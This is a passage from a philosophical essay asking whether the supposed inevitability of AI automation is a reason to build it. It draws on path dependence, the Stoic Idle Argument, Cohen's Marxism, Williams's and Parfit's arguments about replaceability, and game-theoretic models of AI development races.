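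Some of Drago's examples are weaker than others. Wheelbarrows are much less useful on steep paths than on roads, so the Incas may have been right to do without them. And when Drago claims that Roman concrete is the most resilient ever made, he ignores how much load modern steel-reinforced concrete can carry. But he doesn't need every example. The Mexican wheel is enough to show that a society can have a concept for centuries without putting it to its most obvious use, and the Greek machine shows that people can lose a technology. Barnett and colleagues can answer that carts, gears and states eventually spread nearly everywhere, but they often spread through trade and conquest rather than through each society discovering them independently.

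### How early choices stick

Economists have found another reason to doubt that technology has only one course. They call a process path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including accidental ones. Paul David's example, in a 1985 article, was the QWERTY keyboard. Typewriter makers adopted it in the 1870s, partly to stop the metal bars from jamming. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. Both had reason to stay with QWERTY after jamming was no longer a problem.

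The economist W. Brian Arthur published a general model of this in 1989. In a small version, customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between agents and tools. Before anyone has bought either product, half of the customers value agents at 10 and tools at 7.5, and the other half value tools at 10 and agents at 7.5. Each sale of a product adds 1 to its value for later customers, perhaps because the maker learns from experience and other companies write software to go with it.

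A customer who leans towards tools will buy agents once agents are more than 2.5 sales ahead. Suppose the first three customers happen to lean towards agents. The next one leans towards tools, but agents are now worth 7.5 + 3 = 10.5 to her and tools only 10, so she buys agents. That puts agents four ahead, so everyone after her buys them too. If the first three had leaned towards tools, everyone would have bought tools. The two outcomes are equally likely, and it takes nine customers on average for one product to gain the decisive lead of three.

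The market can also settle on the worse product. Suppose each sale of tools adds 1.5 to their value instead of 1. After 20 sales each, tools would be worth 37.5 and agents only 30, even to customers who lean towards agents. But if the first three customers lean towards agents, nobody ever buys tools.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1990 that the best-known example of this is largely a myth. David had cited US Navy tests in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival keyboard soon made up the cost of retraining. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the tests had poor controls and that Dvorak had probably been involved. A more careful government study in 1956 found no such benefit. They also argued that somebody can profit by getting people to switch to a better product. In the example, the maker of tools could offer the fourth customer a discount worth a little more than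 0.5 and recover the money from later sales.

This is a strong objection to the claim that markets often get stuck with bad technologies, but it is much weaker evidence that the course of technology is fixed. If two keyboards are about equally good, nobody can make money by moving people from one to the other, and an early accident can decide which one a billion people use. Early accidents may also decide between designs for larger technologies. Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors largely because the US Navy had chosen that design for submarines, which gave it a lead that other designs never made up. Path dependence of this sort affects which keyboards and reactors people use, but the world still ends up with keyboards and reactors. To find out whether people can do without a technology altogether, we have to look at cases in which they tried.

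### Technologies that people tried to stop

People have stopped human cloning, at least so far. In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed wrote, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, recalls a magazine cover from February 2001 announcing that someone would clone a human in the next 12 months. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Barnett and colleagues call this a genuine counterexample, but point out that only a generation has passed and that clones would take decades to give anybody an advantage. Cloning a human may also have been harder than Seed thought. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 but needed another two decades to clone monkeys by the same method.

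Biological weapons are a mixed case, because the treaty against them stopped some countries and not others. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the treaty banning the weapons opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The United States had a replacement, since it could already deter its enemies with nuclear weapons.

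Airlines replaced supersonic airliners with slower ones. Congress stopped paying for an American model in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. Britain and France built Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service, mainly because they burned so much fuel and jumbo jets could carry people far more cheaply. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban, and companies are trying again, so supersonic travel may only have been delayed.

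Nuclear power went differently in different countries. France built enough reactors in the 1970s and 1980s to supply most of its electricity. American utilities almost stopped ordering new ones after the 1970s, because of costs as well as public opposition, but they kept running many of the reactors they had. Germany closed its last three in 2023 and replaced their output from other sources. Barnett and colleagues say that it's easy to hold back a technology when something else does the job nearly as well and as cheaply. That is a reasonable explanation, and it also means that governments had a real choice. People breathed a lot more coal smoke in some countries than in others as a result. (Solar power, which governments subsidised until it could compete, is another case where substitutes left room for choice.)

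Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons, which have no substitute, the true test. States failed to prevent them from being built. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built six and dismantled them. People have therefore limited the spread of a weapon that offers an enormous advantage, though this is little reassurance if a single owner can cause a disaster.

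Their other examples are the censorship of printing, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American controls on encryption in the 1990s. In each case, a few governments tried to contain something that already existed, while people elsewhere were free to copy it. These examples show how hard it is to contain a useful technology when only some governments try. They provide much less evidence about what would happen if every government able to build a technology agreed not to, which has seldom happened.

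### Can anything count against the thesis?

Drago objects that no evidence could count against the position. He notes that Barnett and colleagues begin by claiming that technologies emerge almost spontaneously when conditions are right, but later claim only that nobody can hold back a technology with overwhelming advantages. He argues that the arrival of such a technology would confirm the position, while defenders could explain a technology's failure to arrive by saying that its advantages weren't overwhelming or that not enough time has passed.

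He is right about how they handle their examples, but the narrower claim could be tested if somebody judged the advantages before knowing the outcome. In the 1960s airlines reserved more than a hundred of Boeing's planned supersonic airliners, so the industry evidently expected speed to be decisive, and it was wrong. If experts often make such mistakes, even a true theory about decisive technologies is a poor guide to which ones are coming. The prediction about AI also has no date. Barnett and colleagues say that agents will replace human labour "in the long-run", so if people still do most of the work in 2070, a defender could ask for more time.

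Popper's distinction between trends and laws helps show what a better version would look like. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argued that a law holds whenever its conditions do, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history. He complained that historicists forgot that trends depend on conditions. A trend that has lasted for centuries may change within a decade if those conditions change. For about 30 years, for instance, each new generation of smaller transistors ran faster without using more power for the same area of chip. In the mid-2000s the transistors became so small that they leaked too much current, and processor speeds almost stopped rising. Computing kept getting cheaper because engineers turned to other methods, such as putting several processors on one chip.

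A defender of inevitability needs a more specific claim than that technology has always advanced. One such claim is that if several rivals can build a technology that would give any of them a decisive advantage, and nobody can enforce an agreement against it, then one of them will build it. This could be true, but people can sometimes change the conditions it depends on.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because a person who knew today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. This is a serious problem for the claim that we will develop the same technologies in the same order, since nobody has thought of most of them yet. It is less of a problem for a forecast about automation, which people have been describing for centuries.

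### What competition selects

The political scientist Allan Dafoe's 2015 article "On Technological Determinism" gives the best account of why such a law might hold. In this account, groups try different technologies and ways of organising themselves, and those that find something useful for war or production grow richer and stronger. Their rivals then copy them, fall behind or lose their independence. After enough rounds, the groups that remain have similar technologies, even if most people in them would have preferred to live differently. The account doesn't assume that anyone wants this result or that technology has a will of its own.

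Dafoe's account also explains why historians disagree. Someone who studies one factory over ten years finds managers and workers arguing about designs, and sees that either side could have won. Someone who compares many states over several centuries finds that those without modern weapons and industry mostly lost their wars. Both can be right, because competition eliminates more losers among many states over centuries than it does in one factory over a decade.

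Japan illustrates how much the course of technology depends on competition. In the sixteenth century, while its warlords were fighting one another, Japanese gunsmiths made large numbers of good firearms. The Tokugawa shoguns then ended the civil wars and restricted contact with foreigners, and for two centuries Japan did little to improve its guns. Historians disagree about how far this was a deliberate choice. When American warships arrived in 1853, the country's leaders decided they had to modernise, and they did so within a few decades. Barnett and colleagues could cite this modernisation as evidence for their view, though critics could reply that Japan had first gone two centuries with little improvement in its guns.

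The case for full automation relies on the same mechanism. Barnett and colleagues compare a person using a vacuum cleaner with a robot that cleans by itself. The person has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once. If robots become good and cheap enough, companies that use them will undercut those that don't, and countries that forbid them may fall behind. This argument is plausible, and it is their best one. But it assumes three things that the history of the telephone can't establish: that the robots' advantage will be large in almost every job, that customers won't pay much for human work, and that governments won't make or enforce common rules.

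Sociologists often distinguish hard from soft determinism. As LibreTexts' *Ogburns Theory* explains, hard determinists think that technology develops independently of social concerns, while soft determinists think that it guides social change but leaves people some say in the outcome. The evidence is against hard determinism and supports a soft version in which some things are more fixed than others. When many people can see that a capability would be valuable, and rivals are competing for it, somebody will probably develop it within a few decades of its becoming possible. Its design and uses are much less fixed. Countries have gone without a technology for generations when they had a substitute or little competition, and a delay that long lasts for most of the lives of the people who chose it.

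The engineer can be confident that agents will be on sale whatever she does, because other companies already sell them. She has much less reason to be confident that agents will replace nearly all workers, or that this will happen at about the same time whatever governments and companies do.

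## If a technology is inevitable, is that a reason to build it?

Suppose Barnett and colleagues are right that AI agents will one day do nearly every job, whatever anyone decides. The engineer who was choosing between agents and tools then knows that her choice won't prevent this, but she still has to decide what to build.

She now knows she can't prevent full automation, so if "ought" implies "can", she seems to have no duty to prevent it. But that doesn't give her a reason to promote it. Similarly, a doctor whose patient will die by evening whatever she does has no duty to save him, but this gives her no reason to hasten his death. The doctor also still has duties to ease his pain and help his family reach him.

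The same principle counts against a duty to promote the outcome. If full automation will come whatever the engineer does, she can't affect whether it ever comes, so there is no point in asking her to make sure that it does.

Some philosophers reject the principle that "ought" implies "can". In 1984 Walter Sinnott-Armstrong described a man who promises to meet a friend at six, then goes to a five o'clock film too far away for him to get back in time. By half past five he can't keep the promise, but it is natural to say that he still ought to. If that is right, people who made an outcome inevitable can't use its inevitability as an excuse. A company that had spent years making agents unstoppable would be in the same position as the man.

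The principle also excuses people only from what is impossible. Barnett and colleagues say that we cannot forgo a transformative technology, but they allow that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Their argument therefore does not rule out a duty to delay or regulate agents.

### The Idle Argument

Ancient philosophers drew the opposite practical lesson from inevitability. The Stoics held that fate settles everything that happens, and an argument against them concluded that in that case nobody need bother to do anything. Cicero (1942), in *De Fato*, a work of 44 BC that H. Rackham translated, gives it roughly as follows:

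1. If it is fated that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Philosophers called this the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero adds that the argument can be made without the word "fate". It could start instead from the claim that "you will recover" has been true from all eternity, and the rest would stay the same.

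Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, replied that some facts are simple and others complex. His example of a simple fact was "Socrates will die on such a day", since Socrates will die then whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he will have him "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". Likewise, if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he must have an opponent. In these complex cases, the outcome and what it depends on are co-fated, or "condestinate" in Rackham's translation. A patient may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover, and may recover because the doctor came.

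So the first premise of the Idle Argument is usually false, because "you will recover" doesn't imply "you will recover whatever you do". Likewise, someone could correctly predict that AI agents will do most jobs by 2060 even if different government action in 2030 would have prevented this.

Chrysippus's reply did not satisfy everyone. Cicero reports that the sceptic Carneades set the Idle Argument aside and argued that if earlier causes necessitate everything, nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, fate doesn't govern everything. Alexander of Aphrodisias later attacked the Stoics with his own version of the Idle Argument. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) concedes that many of his objections to the Stoics fail but defends this one. These disputes are about whether people can be free if everything has a prior cause.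 The engineer only wants to know whether the outcome depends on what she does, and it can depend on that even if her decision has causes of its own.

According to the Idle Argument, people should do nothing because the outcome is certain. Mechanize, the company Barnett and his colleagues founded, invites them to join in for the same reason. If the premise works equally well for both pieces of advice, it probably supports neither.

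Chrysippus's distinction also helps to say what kind of inevitability is at stake. Full automation can't be a simple fact like the day of Socrates's death, because agents don't write themselves from nothing, and somebody has to build at least the first ones. It is more like Milo's match. Milo needs an opponent, but he doesn't need any particular one, and a wrestler who stays at home may not stop him from wrestling. (Whether it matters that another wrestler would take the place is a question about replacement by competitors.)

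### Why fight for a revolution that is bound to come?

Marxists had a version of this problem long before AI developers did. Molyneux, himself a Marxist, asks why we need to fight for socialism if Marx proved that it is inevitable.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the best-known answer. His *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) used the methods of analytic philosophy to defend Marx's theory, which Wolff (2011), in *Gerald Allan Cohen*, describes as a form of technological determinism. According to the theory, human productive power tends to grow throughout history. An economic system such as capitalism lasts as long as it is the best one for developing that power, and a revolution replaces it once it holds the growth back.

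Cohen explained in a footnote how the revolution's inevitability is compatible with political struggle. As Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) quotes him, the revolution is inevitable "because of what men, being rational, are bound to do", not in spite of what they may do. Cohen thought that workers would see that they were better off without capitalism and would act accordingly. If they all stayed at home, there would be no revolution, but he predicted that they wouldn't. Left Voice, a socialist site, calls his view fatalist, which is a mistake if fatalism means that the outcome will come whatever people do.

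The World Socialist Movement's *Marxism and Inevitability* gives a good example from football. If Moscow Dynamo played a team hastily assembled from one village, the result would be inevitable, though nobody on either side would be powerless. Dynamo would win because its players are good and would try to win, and they would lose if they stayed in the dressing room.

This explains how a group can be sure of an outcome and still have to work for it, but not why any one member should work. Dynamo would beat the village with ten men, so it doesn't need its goalkeeper. The certainty of winning gives him no reason to turn up, and if anything it makes his absence matter less. He may have other reasons, such as his contract or not wanting to leave the work to his teammates. Wolff reports that Andrew Levine and Erik Wright made a related criticism of Cohen. They thought he had paid too little attention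 to collective action problems, in which each person does what is sensible for himself and the group fails to do what is sensible for all.

On Cohen's account, the workers are bound to revolt because they have good reasons to, such as shorter hours and freedom from their employers. We infer from those reasons that the revolution is inevitable, so we can't count its inevitability as a further reason. If a cinema catches fire, we can predict that everybody will leave. Their reason for leaving is the fire, and the prediction doesn't give them a second one. A man who hadn't noticed the fire might leave because he saw the crowd leaving, but he would be treating the crowd's movement as evidence of danger.

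Barnett and colleagues similarly derive inevitability from the incentives of companies and countries. The engineer may share some of those incentives. If she would earn more by selling agents, that is a reason for her to build them, whether or not anyone calls them inevitable. But Cohen's workers would benefit from the revolution they carry out, whereas companies would gain by building agents while clerks lose their wages. So predicting that rational people will do something doesn't show that it is good for everyone. We can predict that a hundred fishing boats with no agreed limits will overfish a bay, but it would be odd to give another captain that prediction as a reason to join them.

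### What a helper can change

Barnett and colleagues end their essay with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Drago finds this revealing: "If you truly believe your cause is inevitable ..." He compares Mechanize with Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to start one, and with John Calvin, who taught that God had already settled who would be saved but still preached to convert people.

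The objection that there is no reason to work for an inevitable outcome is an old one. An article from the Mises Institute cites the economist Ludwig von Mises, who said that Marx would have stayed out of politics if he had been consistent. The article calls Marx's talk of easing the birth pangs of socialism a feeble evasion, because in his theory material conditions also determine when socialism arrives, so it can come neither sooner nor later.

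This objection succeeds against someone who thinks that even the date is fixed whatever anybody does. Calvin could avoid it with a version of Chrysippus's reply, by saying that God had ordained the preaching as the means by which people would be saved. Barnett and colleagues have a simpler reply, that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to begin it. They treat the arrival as fixed and the date as open, so they can call for accelerating the inevitable without contradiction, just as doctors can induce a birth that would happen anyway.

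So Drago is wrong if he means that things that are certain to happen never need helpers. But his objection shows that a reason to help has to come from something the helper can change. He suggests that Mechanize has a practical motive for talking about inevitability, which is that AI companies are short of talented people and need to recruit them. He cites reports that Meta offered one researcher $1 billion, was refused, and then offered about $1.5 billion. Companies don't pay such sums for people who make no difference, though some of the difference may be to which company wins rather than how fast the field moves.

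Even if a technology is certain to arrive, people may still be able to decide when it arrives, what form it takes and who controls it. Suppose a town on a river is certain to get a bridge. The council can still decide whether to build it this year or after testing the riverbed, whether it will carry trams, and whether a private owner may charge any toll he likes. Similarly, the certainty that AI agents will arrive does not determine whether people can check their work before it takes effect, or whether three companies own them all.

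The case for changing the date alone is easy to write down. Let D be the number of years by which somebody's help brings full automation forward, and b the net benefit of each of those years. Let q be the probability of disaster that the hurry adds, and L the loss if the disaster happens. The value of hurrying is

V = bD − qL

If we set b to 1, we measure everything in good years of an automated economy. Suppose a company brings automation forward by three months, so D is 0.25, and adds one chance in a thousand of disaster, so q is 0.001. If the loss from the disaster equals 1,000 good years, V is 0.25 − 1, or −0.75, and the company should not hurry. If the loss equals 100 good years, V is 0.25 − 0.1, or +0.15, and the company should hurry. V is zero when L is 250. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows how a very small added risk can outweigh a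 real gain in time.

If nothing can be changed, D and q are both zero, so V is also zero. The strongest kind of inevitability therefore gives no reason to build the technology or to refrain from building it.

A single engineer might bring automation forward by a day and add a proportionally small risk. If her D and q are each a hundredth of the company's, V is a hundredth as large and has the same sign, so the size of her contribution doesn't determine whether she should make it. She may also be able to change one without the other. If she studies why agents fail, she could lower the risk without moving the date, and q would be negative.

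The formula also shows that people can't justify hurrying just by saying how wonderful the automated future will be. If the main cost of a disaster is that we lose that future, then L is b multiplied by the number of good years lost, N. In that case

V = b(D − qN)

and as long as b is positive, its size doesn't affect whether we should hurry. Doubling the value of each good year doubles what we gain by arriving early and also doubles what we risk. What matters is whether D is larger than qN, and N depends, as in Bostrom's calculations, on whose lives count.

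### From inevitable to desirable

So far nothing has shown that b is positive. Many Marxists saw that they needed to show something similar. According to *Can Marxism be rescued?* in the London Review of Books, Lenin, Karl Kautsky and their successors wanted either to give scientific socialism a philosophical basis or to show that the socialist future was desirable as well as inevitable. Cohen's career moved the same way. Wolff reports that Cohen was sure of Marx's theory while writing his book, but afterwards didn't know how to tell whether it was true. He went on to write mainly about justice and equality. *Why Not Socialism?*, also in the London Review of Books, warns against the neat story that Cohen gave up socialism as an inevitability and took it up as a moral choice, and the change was no doubt messier. But a socialist who is no longer sure that socialism will come has to explain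 why anybody should want it.

Barnett and colleagues take this step near the end of their essay, where they argue that full automation is desirable and that we should therefore speed it up. With that premise, their argument is

1. Full automation will come sooner or later.
2. People can make it come sooner.
3. It would be better for it to come sooner.
4. So people have a reason to speed it up.

The conclusion follows just as well without the first line. The reason to help would often be stronger if automation were avoidable. Suppose automation would bring 1,000 good years but might never come. A company that raised the chance of automation by one in a thousand would add one good year on average, while the company in the earlier example, where automation is certain to come, adds only three months.

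Inevitability could still matter to people who would prefer a world that used tools and kept human work forever. If that world is impossible, they have to choose between early and late automation, and they might decide to get it over with. But to justify hurrying, they also need a premise about the effects of delay. Someone who is certain to lose a bad tooth has reason to see a dentist today if waiting would make it worse, but that certainty is no reason to hurry if waiting would let her find a better dentist.

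The essay supports its premise about desirability in two short paragraphs. It predicts vast material abundance and cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives, and says that we might learn to end chronic pain and have much better experiences. These would be enormous benefits, but the essay says that they will "likely far exceed the costs" without saying what the costs are. It doesn't compare early automation with automation ten years later, when people might be better prepared. It also treats the cures as a benefit of automating every job, though curing diseases doesn't require automating unrelated work. Drago would rather build powerful systems for narrow problems, on the model of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That might produce fewer cures than full automation, but the essay gives no reason to think that the additional cures would outweigh the harms of full automation.

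In an article that Drago quotes, Barnett himself describes one possible harm. He guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will crash below what people need to live on within 20 years, and a two in three chance that they will fall below it within 100. He argues that if machines can do every job and some necessary resources, such as land and energy, stay scarce, extra labour will add very little to output.

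Low wages alone would not make automation bad. Many retired people live well without earning any. If output rose tenfold, a 10% tax on it would pay everyone as much as the average person produces today. Mechanize argues in another post that such redistribution will happen, because rich countries already redistribute a lot of income even though the wealthy would prefer they didn't. Drago replies that governments do this while they need people to work, and that most oil states have looked after their citizens much less well than Qatar, Mechanize's example. Barnett concedes that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that automation might then be bad for them.

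Neither side has very good evidence, because today's welfare states have never had to support a population that could not earn, and oil states differ from automated economies in many other ways. But the disagreement is about who will control the machines and what they will owe to everyone else, and showing that the machines are inevitable would not settle it. If fair taxes and shared ownership take time to set up, b might be negative in the first few years and positive later, in which case hurrying would bring the bad years forward too.

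### Reasons to prepare

Inevitability does give people reasons of another kind. World Socialist Movement observes that we can use a kettle only because heating water reliably makes steam. Similarly, people who know that something is coming can plan around it and stop spending money on preventing it. Suppose a city can spend 20 million on preparations that would save it 50 million if agents replaced most of its office workers. If that is certain to happen, preparing saves the city 30 million more than it costs. But the preparations are worth paying for at any probability above 40 per cent, so people can prepare without first settling the argument about determinism.

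Some of these preparations are ways to adapt to a world with less paid work. Rich countries raise about half of their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, most of which come out of wages. A government that expects wages to collapse has a reason to find another source of revenue before that happens. Schools would have a reason to consider what purposes they serve besides preparing students for jobs.

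Insuring workers against losing their jobs to agents is harder. Life insurance works although everybody dies, because nobody knows who will die next year and the survivors' premiums can pay the families of those who do. Workers could insure one another in the same way if agents took a few jobs at a time, but if agents took most jobs in the same two years, hardly anyone would still be paying premiums. People would then need something that gains value when labour loses it, such as a public fund that owns shares in the companies that sell agents. They would have to set it up while their votes and savings still gave them influence.

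Most of these preparations take time, so believing that automation is inevitable can be a reason to slow it down. Suppose a government needs eight years to move its taxes from wages to profits, but expects agents to replace most workers in five. A three-year delay would be valuable to it even if it had no hope of stopping the agents and didn't want to.

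## If others will build it anyway, is that a reason to build it?

The engineer might doubt that agents are inevitable but still be sure that another company will start this project next week if she turns it down. People defend many jobs this way. Bernard Williams gave the standard philosophical example in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973).

George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post at a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the post will go to a rival with no scruples, who will push the work much harder.

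This reply runs two arguments together. If somebody else will do the same work, George can't prevent any weapons by refusing, so he loses one reason to refuse, but he doesn't gain a reason to accept. The rival's zeal does give him one, because George could slow the research down by taking the rival's place. Norbert Wiener's worry about venal engineers was of this second kind. (George also needs the money, but another job would provide that.)

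Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would come later. But that advice depends on how much difference he would make.

### What a replacement leaves undone

Suppose a person's work would bring a project forward by ten days, but others would do nine tenths of that work if she left. Her counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happens with and without her, is one day. If her work would bring the project forward by T days and others would do a share ρ of it, her contribution is (1 − ρ)T.

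If others would build the technology anyway, we should discount both the benefits and the harms of one person's work. Suppose each day of earlier arrival saves ten lives through better medicine and causes twelve deaths through accidents. Bringing the technology forward by ten days saves 100 lives and causes 120 deaths, and bringing it forward by one day saves 10 and causes 12. The work does more harm than good in both cases. People often discount only the harms or only the benefits. A recruit may tell his friends that the company would do just as much damage without him, while telling himself that he is helping to cure cancer. He should also ask whether somebody else would have cured it.

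Replaceability weakens the recruit's reason to refuse the job, but his salary is the same however easily the company could replace him. The salary may therefore outweigh a tenth of the harm but not all of it. So replaceability can tip a decision towards taking a job without being a reason to take it.

George's replacement would also work differently. Suppose the rival would bring a weapon ten days nearer, and George only four. If George takes the job instead of the rival, he delays the weapon by six days. But the rival, who still needs work, may go to a second laboratory with a vacancy that nobody else can fill. Together they would then bring the weapon 14 days nearer instead of ten, so George would have sped it up by four days. Anyone relying on a figure like nine tenths therefore needs to know how many suitable people are looking for work. Meta's reported billion-dollar offer suggests that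 for some jobs there are very few.

Taking the job also helps only if George does it worse than his rival would. If he works slowly enough to make a difference, his employer may notice and replace him with the rival.

### Integrity and complicity

Williams doubted that George should take the job even if the older man had all his facts right. He objected to what he called negative responsibility, the doctrine that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. As Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) puts the complaint, the doctrine makes us responsible for things that other people do. Under it, George's duty to join the laboratory gets stronger the more ruthless his rival is. Williams thought that a person's deepest commitments are part of what makes his actions his own, and that George would lose his integrity if he had to give up his commitments whenever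 other people's plans changed which action would have the best consequences.

This objection is partly right, but it settles less than it seems to. The people whom the weapons would kill have a strong interest in slower research and very little in George's convictions. Williams accepted that results can sometimes outweigh a person's convictions. In his other example, a captor will kill twenty captives unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, which would save the other nineteen. Williams conceded that Jim probably should. The objection also protects only commitments that a person already has, so an engineer who has never minded agents can't use it to decide whether to mind them.

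The complicity objection holds that people who take part in a wrong share the blame for it, even if it would have gone ahead without them. This applies whatever George's convictions are. A court would not acquit a getaway driver because the gang had a second driver waiting. Jonathan Glover noted in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) that most of us are reluctant to take the "someone else will" argument very seriously, but that it is hard to dispute if we judge decisions mainly by their consequences.

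Glover distinguished several arguments that go by the name "it makes no difference". One is that a contribution is too small to notice. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, yet they all go hungry again. Glover's answer, the Principle of Divisibility, is that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm they cause together.

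That answer works for small contributions, but replaceability is a different problem. A bandit who stays at home saves the villagers a hundred beans between them, whereas if George refuses to take part, somebody else will take his place.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered harms that would still happen if any one contributor had not acted. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say he made no difference. Parfit replied that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, and that the relevant group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This fits the gunmen better than it fits George, because everyone at the laboratory could refuse and others might take their places. The smallest group that could have prevented the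 weapons would then include chemists who never worked there, and it is odd to blame them for taking part.

Parfit also gave a case in which ignoring replacements would be a mistake. Four people can raise a lift by standing on a platform, which would save a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, and your share of the rescue would be 25 lives. But a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself. You should go, since 110 people would then live instead of 100. Someone who joins a famous AI laboratory to share the credit for its discoveries may be making the same mistake as someone who stays on the platform.

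Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that individual acts matter more than they appear to, because one of them usually triggers the effect. If a shop orders 25 more chickens each time it sells 25, most customers change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is that the shop orders one more. Similarly, an engineer may have a one in 25 chance of completing a team that makes agents arrive 25 weeks sooner, so her expected effect is one week. But if ten other applicants are waiting, her chance of being decisive is close to zero, and on Kagan's account so is her responsibility for the result.

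Julia Nefsky replied that some collective harms have no trigger. She later argued that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making the difference, as long as the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Probably no single signature was decisive, but the signatures clearly helped. Nefsky's view seems to me the most useful of these for someone in George's position, because it gives him a reason to ask whether enough other chemists might refuse too.

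People who accept the argument from replaceability can become the replacements it assumes. If a hundred chemists all oppose the weapons, but each takes the job because the other ninety-nine would, the laboratory can always fill the position. Glover discussed the worry that people would use such arguments to rationalise terrible behaviour, and the suggestion, as Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) describes it, that the few who can be trusted with the idea should keep it secret. The argument is already far too well known in the AI industry to be kept secret there.

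### Two games between developers

When Google gave up its Maven contract, other companies, reportedly including Palantir, took on the work. Even if a company's employees refuse together, another company can replace theirs. Companies and countries therefore also face the question of whether to build something because others will.

Suppose two developers each decide whether to pause or build. The numbers below are one developer's payoffs, counting everything it cares about, from profit to survival.

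| | The other pauses | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 5 in the first game, 3 in the second | 2 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that builds gets 5 instead of 4 if the other pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if the other builds. Building is better either way, so neither developer needs to predict what the other will do, and "they will build it anyway" adds nothing to the case for building.

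The second game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Let p be the chance that the other developer pauses. Pausing is worth 4p, and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is better when p is above two thirds, so the right choice depends on what each developer predicts the other will do. If each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will pause, both build and get 2, although each would get 4 if they both paused. Anyone who persuades them that the other side is bound to build lowers their estimate of p and may make the prediction come true.

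The first game can turn into the second. If inspectors could catch a developer that builds alone and impose a penalty worth 2, its payoff would fall from 5 to 3. In both games, each developer gains by moving from mutual building to mutual pausing. So a company that says competition forces it to build has an equally good reason to support a rule that binds everyone. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported on one company that seemed to have drawn that conclusion.

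*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says a central assumption of people who want their country to race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is that countries face a prisoner's dilemma. The paper disputes this because racing leaves less time for caution, the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers think, and racing makes rivals more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

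A shared danger doesn't guarantee restraint, though. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the catastrophe is. This may be because, if your rival is going to build a system that may destroy you both, you face that loss whether or not you build one too, so it doesn't affect your choice.

The risk drops out of a developer's decision only if the developer's own system adds none. Suppose each system has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Two systems then give a risk of 19 per cent, so a developer who builds because a rival is building still adds nine percentage points. This differs from George's case, where a zealous rival takes the laboratory job if he refuses it, because a second AI developer often adds to the first rather than replacing it.

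### How a race wears away safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of such a race in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner causes a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0.

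The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if someone else does. Suppose the leading team is ahead by Δ in capability, and every team knows this. The second team can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It gains by doing so if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), in other words if s is greater than Δ/e. So the leader can't afford a safety level above Δ/e, and the risk of disaster is

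1 − Δ/e

or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the risk is 20 per cent. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the risk rises to 60 per cent.

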